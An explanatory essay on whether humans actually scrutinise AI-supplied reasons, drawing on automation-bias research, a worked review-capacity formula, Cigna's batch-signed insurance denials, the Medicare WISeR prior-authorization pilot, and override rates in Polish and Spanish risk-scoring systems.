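# Human scrutiny of AI-supplied reasons at scale

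## What checking a reason requires, and how volume and disuse threaten it

Public bodies, courts, insurers and online platforms use artificial intelligence to recommend decisions about people, and increasingly to write the justification too. An AI-supplied reason is an AI system's statement of why a decision about a person or case is justified. Many institutions that rely on these reasons keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output, or may overrule it, before it takes effect. This protects people only if it involves scrutiny, in which someone checks the reason against the evidence and the rule closely enough that a bad reason would probably be rejected. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without any check that could have led to rejection. The paperwork seldom shows whether scrutiny or rubber-stamping took place, because both end in the same signature.

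### What a reader needs

In an invented but ordinary case, a city housing office writes to a tenant: "We have refused your application for rent support. Your household's income in March was $2,610, above the limit of $2,400 for two people." An AI system read the file, recommended the refusal and drafted the explanation. Every figure in the letter is correct, but $350 of the March income was a tax refund, which the scheme's rules exclude. The income that counts is $2,260, so the refusal is wrong.

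To catch this, a reader needs the evidence (the bank statement itself, since the total hides the refund) and the rule, including its clause on refunds. The reader also needs time to compare them and enough competence to suspect that such a clause exists. Competence can be the most expensive of these. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) contrast software, where errors surface quickly, with law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. The reader also needs the authority to stop the letter and a motive to look for errors. A reviewer with a daily quota and no penalty for missed errors may have little motive. Having more of one condition rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, an expert with plenty of time cannot find the refund in a summary that omits it.

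The official who approves the letter, the judge who reviews it and the tenant who receives it each meet a different set of these conditions. The official has the file and the power to stop the letter, but also has a queue of other letters. A judge or tribunal member has legal training and independence, but sees only the cases that someone contests. The tenant knows where the $350 came from and cares most about the answer, but may never have seen the rule and can only ask somebody else to change the decision. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026) treats making a decision and later reviewing it as inseparable parts of one system. That holds here, because when the official checks less carefully, the missed errors become work for tenants and courts.

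Courts have little spare capacity. The large language models that write the drafts have also made complaints and claims easier to write, and Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that Britain's backlog of asylum appeals nearly doubled in a year, and that immigration judges have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help prepare cases. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) expects judicial review to be an important part of regulating AI, but acknowledges that it is not the only or even the primary method.

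Written reasons serve all three readers. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* gives the orthodox view that reasons let people understand decisions that affect them, make judicial review easier and support public confidence. Canadian law builds a test on this view. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Vavilov* decision, administrators must justify their decisions with reasons that are transparent and intelligible to the person affected. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, points to experiments in which generative AI, given the parties' submissions and the relevant law, produced persuasive and legally grounded reasons. These results weaken lawyers' long-held assumption that AI would fail such a test because it could give no reasons at all.

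This partly helps the tenant, because a sentence with figures in it is easier to contest than a code. But when an official had to write the explanation, a well-argued paragraph was some evidence that a person had read the file. A generated paragraph doesn't provide that evidence, however good it is, because producing it takes almost no effort.

### How attention and skill fade

Psychologists who study how people work with machines distinguish two ways a reviewer with the file open can still miss the refund. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments together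 and traced both to attention. The review found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, as in typical office work, and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

In the housing office, a complacent reviewer never opens the bank statement. A biased reviewer opens it, sees a line marked as a tax refund, and concludes that the system must have accounted for it. More time may help the complacent reviewer, but it does much less for the biased one, who saw the evidence and gave it too little weight.

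Loss of skill works more slowly, and the classic account of it comes from process plants and flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who automates a process leaves the operator to monitor the automation and do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore handles the hard cases, which demand more skill than average, after long stretches without the practice that maintains skill. People acquire knowledge only by using it and seeing how their choices turn out, and knowledge they seldom use becomes harder to retrieve. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

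A caseworker who decided rent claims by hand for ten years and now approves drafts may lose the ability to decide claims through disuse, which is called deskilling. A recruit who has only ever approved drafts never acquired that ability. Boughey notes a similar concern about students, called "cognitive surrender", and experimenters have since looked for such effects among doctors and accountants.

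Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They may tick a compulsory box on an approval screen just as inattentively. Her most serious objection was that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person monitoring it has no obvious standard by which to accept or reject them, and so has "an impossible task".

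This last point applies only partly to offices. The tenant's reviewer has the rules of the scheme as a standard, and can see that the draft is wrong by reading the clause on refunds, without having to match the machine's calculations. A refusal letter is also less urgent than a failing reactor. Where the machine's output is a risk estimate drawn from thousands of past cases, checking it comes much closer to being impossible. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was not possible. She also recommended computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. She added that the most successful systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

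### The arithmetic of escaped errors

A small formula shows how volume and attention combine:

**escaped errors = N × e × (1 − q × d)**

If an office makes N decisions and a share e of them are wrong, it makes N × e wrong decisions. If people review a share q of all decisions and catch a share d of the wrong recommendations they review (the detection rate), then N × e × (1 − q × d) wrong decisions escape. This formula holds if reviewers see everything or a random sample. An office that could pick out the suspicious cases in advance would catch more errors.

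Suppose the housing office's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Ten reviewers working 360 minutes each have 3,600 minutes between them. They can spend 21.6 seconds on each case if they review everything, or four minutes on each if they review a random sample of 900. The detection rates below are assumptions, not measurements, chosen to illustrate a plausible contrast between a glance and a proper look.

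| Plan | Time per case | Assumed detection rate | Errors caught per day | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, all 10,000 cases | 22 seconds | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Ten reviewers, random 900 cases | 4 minutes | 80% | about 14 | about 186 |
| About 111 reviewers, all 10,000 cases | 4 minutes | 80% | 160 | 40 |

Reviewing 9% of the cases properly catches slightly more errors than glancing at all of them, though the advantage is small enough that chance would reverse it on some days. It disappears if a glance catches more than 7.2% of errors, or if a four-minute review catches fewer than about 56%. When review time is fixed, the better method is the one that catches more errors per minute. If a reviewer must open the file and find the rule before they can spot any error, the first few seconds achieve little, and it is better to review fewer cases properly. A quick look at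 every case is better when the typical error is obvious.

The two plans differ more in what the office learns from them. Hurried review yields ten reversals in 10,000 decisions, an apparent error rate of 0.1%. A manager could read that as proof of an excellent system, even though the reviewers missed most of the errors. Fourteen reversals in 900 decisions give a rate of 1.6%, close to the true 2%.

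The formula omits correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, which biases it towards hasty review. If hasty reviewers overturned just 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they would create 98 new errors a day while removing 10. The same rate of wrongful reversals in the random sample would create about nine new errors. The value of d also falls as a shift wears on and as errors become rarer, so a more accurate system can have less attentive reviewers.

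Naito (2026) builds a general argument on nearly the same expression in *Flow-by-Flow*. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time each takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. Beyond that, some items go unreviewed or all of them get less care. If the overload persists, the review becomes nominal, meaning that people still sign but their signatures no longer depend on what is in the file. In the housing office, V × L is 40,000 minutes and C is 3,600, so reviewers have 9% of the time they need.

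If the load grows at a compound rate, a round of hiring only delays the overload, because each added reviewer raises capacity once while the load keeps multiplying. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the staff delays it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Better AI may not prevent the overload either. If the housing system's error rate halved while its caseload doubled, it would still make 200 errors a day, and the random sample of 900 would catch about seven of them instead of 14.

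Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, though one piece of evidence comes from patent examination long before generative AI. When patent examiners' promotions cut the hours allotted to each application, the examiners searched less and granted more, and the average validity of the patents they granted fell. Volume has also risen in some places. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

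Naito's argument covers institutions that do not control how much work the public sends them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. As a temporary measure, Naito proposes that they cap the load they admit, measured by countable features such as pages and claims. Many of the decisions at issue here are instead made by bodies such as insurers and benefits offices, which cannot choose how many people apply but do choose how quickly their software issues refusals and how many people check them. When such a body spends 22 seconds on each case, the overload is a management decision, and the body could end it by slowing the refusals or hiring more reviewers.

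### Why it matters for legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives a reason to think that something would be missing even if an office's letters were mostly right and it accepted 186 wrong ones a day for the sake of speed, leaving appeals to correct some of them. By algocracy he means a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so structure and limit what people can do within it. He sets aside privacy and concentrates on opacity, the possibility that people cannot follow the rational basis of decisions that bind them. He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy because it narrows the scope for both.

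Danaher argues that people subject to coercive decisions must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind them. Taxpayers might be content to know that an algorithm picks out likely evaders, without knowing what triggers an audit, but he thinks coercing people on those terms fails to respect them as moral equals. He also doubts that a right to human review would solve the problem, because some systems cannot be interpreted at all, and ordinary citizens and courts would depend on a small group of experts to explain the rest. That would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

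Danaher wrote before machines could draft fluent reasons, which affect the two halves of his first premise, comprehension and participation, unequally. The tenant can understand the letter, but it is unclear whether the explanation is true to the file and whether anyone with the power to change the outcome has engaged with it. A readable reason that no one had time to test nominally meets the demand for comprehension but does not improve participation.

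Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also in large part because states and economies need human labour and cooperation. Officials interpret rules with discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. A government that needs taxpayers has reason to keep them productive, whereas one that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI takes over these functions, democratic institutions may survive in form while the pressure on them to serve people fades. Any review of AI decisions may also come to depend on more AI.

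For the housing office, the argument implies that the number of human reviewers matters less than whether they can use their discretion. An official with time to read files can notice that a rule is producing cruel results, and can stall, complain or tell a journalist, but one who approves a draft every 22 seconds can do none of this, even if the organisation chart is unchanged. This is an inference from a theory about whole societies, and the theory has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people organise, and institutions reverse course. The objection is a reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about AI-supplied reasons, because opposition depends on people noticing that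 something is wrong, and persuasive reasons that get only nominal review make that harder.

### The human record

A sceptic might doubt that anyone ever scrutinised such decisions properly. Before AI, overworked caseworkers refused claims with a stock phrase, supervisors countersigned the refusals, and most people refused had no expert to consult. The hurried patent examiners and the applicants' drafters were also human. Danaher concedes much of this. Algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, people carry implicit biases that a carefully built system might reduce, and citizens have always deferred to specialists whose reasoning they could not follow. He replies that such deference was a compromise worth escaping, and that data-driven systems may widen the gap between those who understand and those who do not. Lord Sales was more hopeful in a 2024 speech, suggesting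 that AI could make administration more responsive by putting the individual into a conversation with it.

A comparison of error counts gives the sceptic's case its force. If unaided caseworkers in the housing office got 6% of decisions wrong (a hypothetical figure, like the others) and no one reviewed them, 600 tenants a day would receive a wrong letter, against 190 under the AI system with the most cursory review in the table. Someone who judges procedures by their results alone would find this decisive. Naito answers that the absolute number of failures matters most where errors do severe harm, and that failures multiply if volume grows faster than accuracy. That is a good answer for a patent office facing a surge in applications, but it does not help where the caseload is stable, as it may be in a rent scheme.

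Even so, two differences remain. First, people who decided cases themselves, even badly, were practising the judgement that reviewers need, so the old arrangement trained its own reviewers. By Bainbridge's account, approving drafts does not provide that practice. Second, the pattern of error changes. A hundred caseworkers misread the rules in different ways, so a tenant refused by one might have succeeded with another, whereas a single system that mishandles tax refunds is liable to mishandle them in every file. One correction can then fix all later letters, which no amount of retraining could do for a hundred people, but someone first has to open enough files to see the pattern.

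## Doctors who sign insurance denials: Cigna and the Medicare pilot

In many American states, an insurer must have one of its own doctors, called a medical director, review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. The doctor judges whether the care was medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition called for it. The insurer sets the pace of this review, and some payment schemes also pay the reviewing company for each refusal.

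### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

In autumn 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. A medical director signed the denial letter, which called the test not medically necessary. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the case with The Capitol Forum and found from internal records that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

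The process behind the letter was PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against the list. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. Otherwise, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed such denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

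PxDx is more than a decade old and, as described here, involves no machine learning. It is still a useful case because its reason for a denial, that the test does not match the diagnosis, is about as simple as a machine-supplied reason can be. If doctors sign off on such a simple reason without checking it, a more fluent explanation is unlikely to make them more careful.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 of the claims. This would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace, compared with about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing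 how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

The savings depended on this speed. In an ordinary denial, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, a process that former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. It added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed even a $200 review, the reviews would have cost nearly $3.6 million and the change would have lost money.

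Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He said reviewing each one by hand would be an administrative hassle and require many more medical directors. If doctors have settled in advance which diagnoses justify a test, applying their list takes no medical judgement, and a second doctor adds only cost. But this holds only where the billing codes contain everything relevant to the decision. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test on a suspicion, which is hard to express in a billing code. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, also block wrongly coded claims automatically, but their system does not reject payment on medical grounds.

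Van Terheyden's appeal also showed that a doctor can review a case individually and still give a poor reason for denying it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

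Cigna disputes ProPublica's account, calling it biased and incomplete. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they can deny payment but not care. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the motion to dismiss that suit, in which Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

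A procedure that compares two codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, but whether the doctors looked at the claims matters more than the label. Cigna's denial on that point is hard to assess because the company did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers or offer another figure for the time its doctors spent. A former executive who had no part in developing PxDx doubted that its purpose was faster payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

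### What the court allowed

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023. The most informative ruling in the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 31 March 2025. To decide whether a complaint states a valid legal claim, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the order does not find that any Cigna doctor spent 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim. Two of the three legal claims rest on ERISA, the federal law that governs employers' benefit plans.

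| Claim by the six patients | What the court did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed it for all six | They had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Allowed it for three, dismissed it for three | Evidence showed that PxDx had not processed the other three patients' claims |
| Unfair competition (California law) | Allowed it for two, dismissed it for four | The same three patients, plus one who had sued too late |

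The court let the patients amend the claims it dismissed, and its reasoning on the claims it allowed bears on what a human in the loop must do. According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that even on the patients' account, doctors used the system and therefore made the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the standard most favourable to the insurer. He rejected the idea that an algorithm's decision becomes the doctor's "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law separately allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that the complaint described a violation of that law, and remarked that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee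 the algorithm.

The order also shows how little patients can learn about how their claims were denied. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, was one of the three whose claims PxDx had not processed. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letter existed for these three. They had no evidence to contradict this. Another patient had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's 2023 article. By then he was too late to bring two of his three claims.

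Cigna filed its answer in May 2025. Later that month the two sides submitted a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which the patients still described the case as a proposed class action. No later ruling on whether Cigna broke the law has been found.

Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), filed for the patients, alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that about 80% of appeals succeed. No court has tested either figure. If both applied to the 300,000 denials, 600 patients would have appealed and 480 would have won. That success rate would not mean that 80% of all the denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna itself estimated, in a document that ProPublica saw, that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. That is 25 times the alleged rate, but it would still leave 95% of the denials unchallenged.

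### A pilot that pays for denials

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get permission first. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year test of a different approach in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Six technology companies, one for each state, use AI to help review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

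Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have Medicare hold the bill for review. The company normally has three days to answer a request, or two if delay could endanger the patient. Before it refuses a request, a clinician must medically review it and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria. The guide sets no such requirement for approvals. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to discuss the case with a clinician with relevant specialist expertise.

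For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company:

**payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q**

B is Medicare's average spending on that service in the area, which stands in for the spending averted by the refusal. D is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies earn nothing for savings Medicare was already making. Q is a quality multiplier based on measures such as accuracy and timeliness. It is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. The table uses an invented B of $4,000 and a D of 10%.

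| Company's decision | Payment |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Refuses it, top quality band | $900 |
| Refuses it, middle quality band | $855 |
| Refuses it, lowest quality band | $810 |
| Refuses it, and the doctor or patient later gets the refusal overturned | $0 |

The quality adjustment is small compared with the reward for refusing. A company that fell from the top quality band to the lowest would lose 10% of its income, but could recover it by issuing about 11% more refusals that were not overturned.

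When the company loses an appeal, CMS withholds or takes back its fee for that case. There is no added fine, so apart from the cost of handling the dispute, the company ends up where it would have been if it had approved the request at the start. The payment formula does not penalize wrongful refusals that nobody challenges. Patients can't directly appeal a refusal given before treatment. The doctor must either resubmit the request or provide the treatment, bill for it, and appeal once the claim is denied. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no bill to appeal, and the company can keep the fee whether the treatment was wasteful or badly needed.

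CMS, by contrast, says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the design discourages improper refusals. A company receives at most one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so it gains by deciding correctly the first time. CMS also says that it will audit decisions regularly and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the programme for poor performance. Removal would cost a company far more than a 10% cut, so the threat of it is probably the strongest safeguard, provided that the audits find the wrongful refusals. Under the guide, doctors are also exempt from review once a company has approved at least 90% of their requests, over a minimum of ten. This should leave reviewing clinicians more time for doubtful cases.

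The pilot also addresses a real problem. Doctors paid for each procedure have a financial reason to perform more of them, and extra procedures can harm patients as well as waste money. But reviewers can correct for this without a financial stake in refusals. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson notes that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

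### What the released records show

Most of what the public knows about the pilot's operation comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records in March 2026. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, presented the first thousand or so pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, added more than 800 in October. The second batch includes letters from the first three months of the pilot, in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Hanson describes the letters and the replies:

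| Company and state | What CMS wrote | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said that it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters on advance requests | Blamed a compressed start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review; said that it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
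| Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors had received blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

A blank denial letter prevents every later stage of scrutiny, because it gives the doctor and the patient no stated reason to check. It also raises doubts about whether a clinician reviewed the case properly, although a software fault may have emptied the letter after a proper review. Zyter's defence relies on this separation between clinical review and delivery, and the letters are not enough to establish whether it is right.

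The refusal figures are just as hard to interpret. According to EFF, two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Virtix's high rate may not reflect bad decisions. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and a company may refuse a request for technical errors or missing paperwork. Somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the files to tell whether Virtix's refusals were wrong. Innovaccer, by contrast, warned CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was fully working. Neither company's rate is strong evidence of how well its clinicians judge requests.

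The evidence of harm concerns delay more than wrongful refusal. One request went unanswered for 83 days. An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Doctors who gave feedback on Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints. Federal officials maintained that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

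CMS has acted most visibly against late decisions. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions. Patients need prompt answers, but a company can meet a deadline by hiring more clinicians or by rushing the ones it has, and turnaround times don't show which it did.

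Members of Congress have asked for the number of overturned decisions, the audit results and measures of performance, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). In their letter (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026), they object that the turnaround times CMS reports appear to stop at the company's decision, before the doctor receives the tracking number needed to submit a claim.

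No public record appears to show how long the clinicians spend on each case or how often they reject the AI's recommendation (the override rate), the two figures that would be most useful for judging their review. EFF's catalogue of the released documents lists contracts, status reports, audit procedures, quality measures and complaints, but has no category for review time or overrides. CMS is still producing documents, so the figures may yet be released. Without them, nobody outside the programme can tell whether its clinicians work like Cigna's doctors or like the independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's record.

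The caseload allows careful review. At 20 minutes each, the 20,000 refusals would have taken about 6,700 hours, or about 13 clinicians working full time for three months. If a clinician costs $150 an hour (an assumption), 20 minutes of review costs $50, against the $900 fee in the example above. Companies in WISeR can therefore afford scrutiny that would have been too expensive for Cigna's small claims. The financial pressure is on the result of the review, because the company gives up a possible $900 each time a clinician decides that the AI was wrong to recommend a refusal. The guide does not explain how companies pay their clinicians, and nothing released so far shows that a clinician changed a decision for money. But a manager comparing two honest reviewers would find the one who overturns fewer refusals more profitable.

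### What a required signature secures

The future of WISeR, the Medicare pilot, is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, while a House committee approved a spending bill that would have defunded it. That bill stalled, and WISeR continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. Repeal would end the pilot's payment scheme, but private insurers would still employ doctors to sign denials.

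A required signature stops a company from openly issuing medical refusals with no clinician involved, and it attaches a licensed person's name to each refusal. It can also slow the company down, but only by the time it takes to sign. Cigna's doctors signed so quickly that the requirement put almost no limit on how many claims the company could refuse.

The patients' plans and California law both required a doctor's decision, so the patients who sued Cigna argued that signing a denial with a click did not count as one. A judge agreed that this would be a breach if they proved the facts. They could argue in such detail because Cigna had recorded how quickly its doctors worked and reporters had obtained the records. A Medicare patient in Washington whose treatment Virtix refuses to approve is also entitled to a clinician's review, but has no comparable record to show if that review didn't happen.

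## Officials and judges given risk scores: too little disagreement, or the wrong kind

Nobody outside WISeR knows how often its clinicians overrule the software. The figure is public for some European systems that score people, and it tends to be low. Polish job-centre staff changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases, and Spanish police officers change their system's rating in about 5%. Critics of automated government cite such numbers as proof that human review is a formality. American judges, however, often depart from the risk scores they receive, and most seem to gain little accuracy by doing so.

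### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Eight of the 24 items in the score came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Profile III was for people with the least "employment potential". It shut them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal.

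The counsellor could change the profile before confirming it. Tarkowski, in *Poland*, cites official data showing that staff did so in less than 1% of cases. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, gives the figure as 0.58%, from a 2015 labour ministry document. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so this rate amounts to one or two changes per full caseload. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to disagree and had been willing to, but did so rarely.

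The software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. A counsellor who did so had to type a justification, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from its data protection supervisor, adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors also had little time. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less.

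Counsellors could also disagree less openly, because they supplied most of the answers that the algorithm scored. The form listed 22 possible answers to a question about what made it hard to find work, but none of them was homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what seemed to be the real problem. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the automated score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

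In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% therefore understates how often counsellors disagreed. But this hidden disagreement hardly counts as scrutiny, because the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and nobody could later check whether the counsellor had steered the result for a good reason. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, notes that earlier research on oversight had concentrated on people's cognitive limits, and finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also shaped what staff did.

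In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. A campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, ended the scheme by persuading the national human rights commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year. According to Tarkowski, the commissioner had objected to the lack of any means of redress and to the legal basis for collecting personal data, but had not challenged the algorithm itself.

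### Police ratings in Spain and prison ratings in Catalonia

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into VioGén, a program that rates the risk of another assault. The Interior Ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* explains that each risk level carries specific protection measures. At the lowest levels officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

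The 95% figure has circulated for more than a decade. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, repeats it and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have measured the rate again or quoted the old number. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can raise a score by hand. If officers only raise scores, the other 5% contains no corrections of ratings that were too high.

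The investigation also gives some idea of the errors officers might have caught. At least 247 women assessed by VioGén have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the program had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. It is hard to calculate an error rate from these figures. If most women who report violence receive a low rating, many of the deaths will fall in that group even when the tool ranks women well. Protection for women with high ratings also prevents some killings that would have shown those ratings to be right.

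A risk rating can't be wrong in the way the housing office's rent letter was, because it states a probability. Of the women VioGén rated low-risk, 14% reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated negligible-risk. If "low" means roughly one chance in seven, these ratings were accurate forecasts, but they still left many women in danger. An officer can't tell from one woman's file whether her true chance is one in seven or one in three. The officer can only look for something the questions missed, such as a threat she mentioned after the interview, and judge whether it justifies raising the rating.

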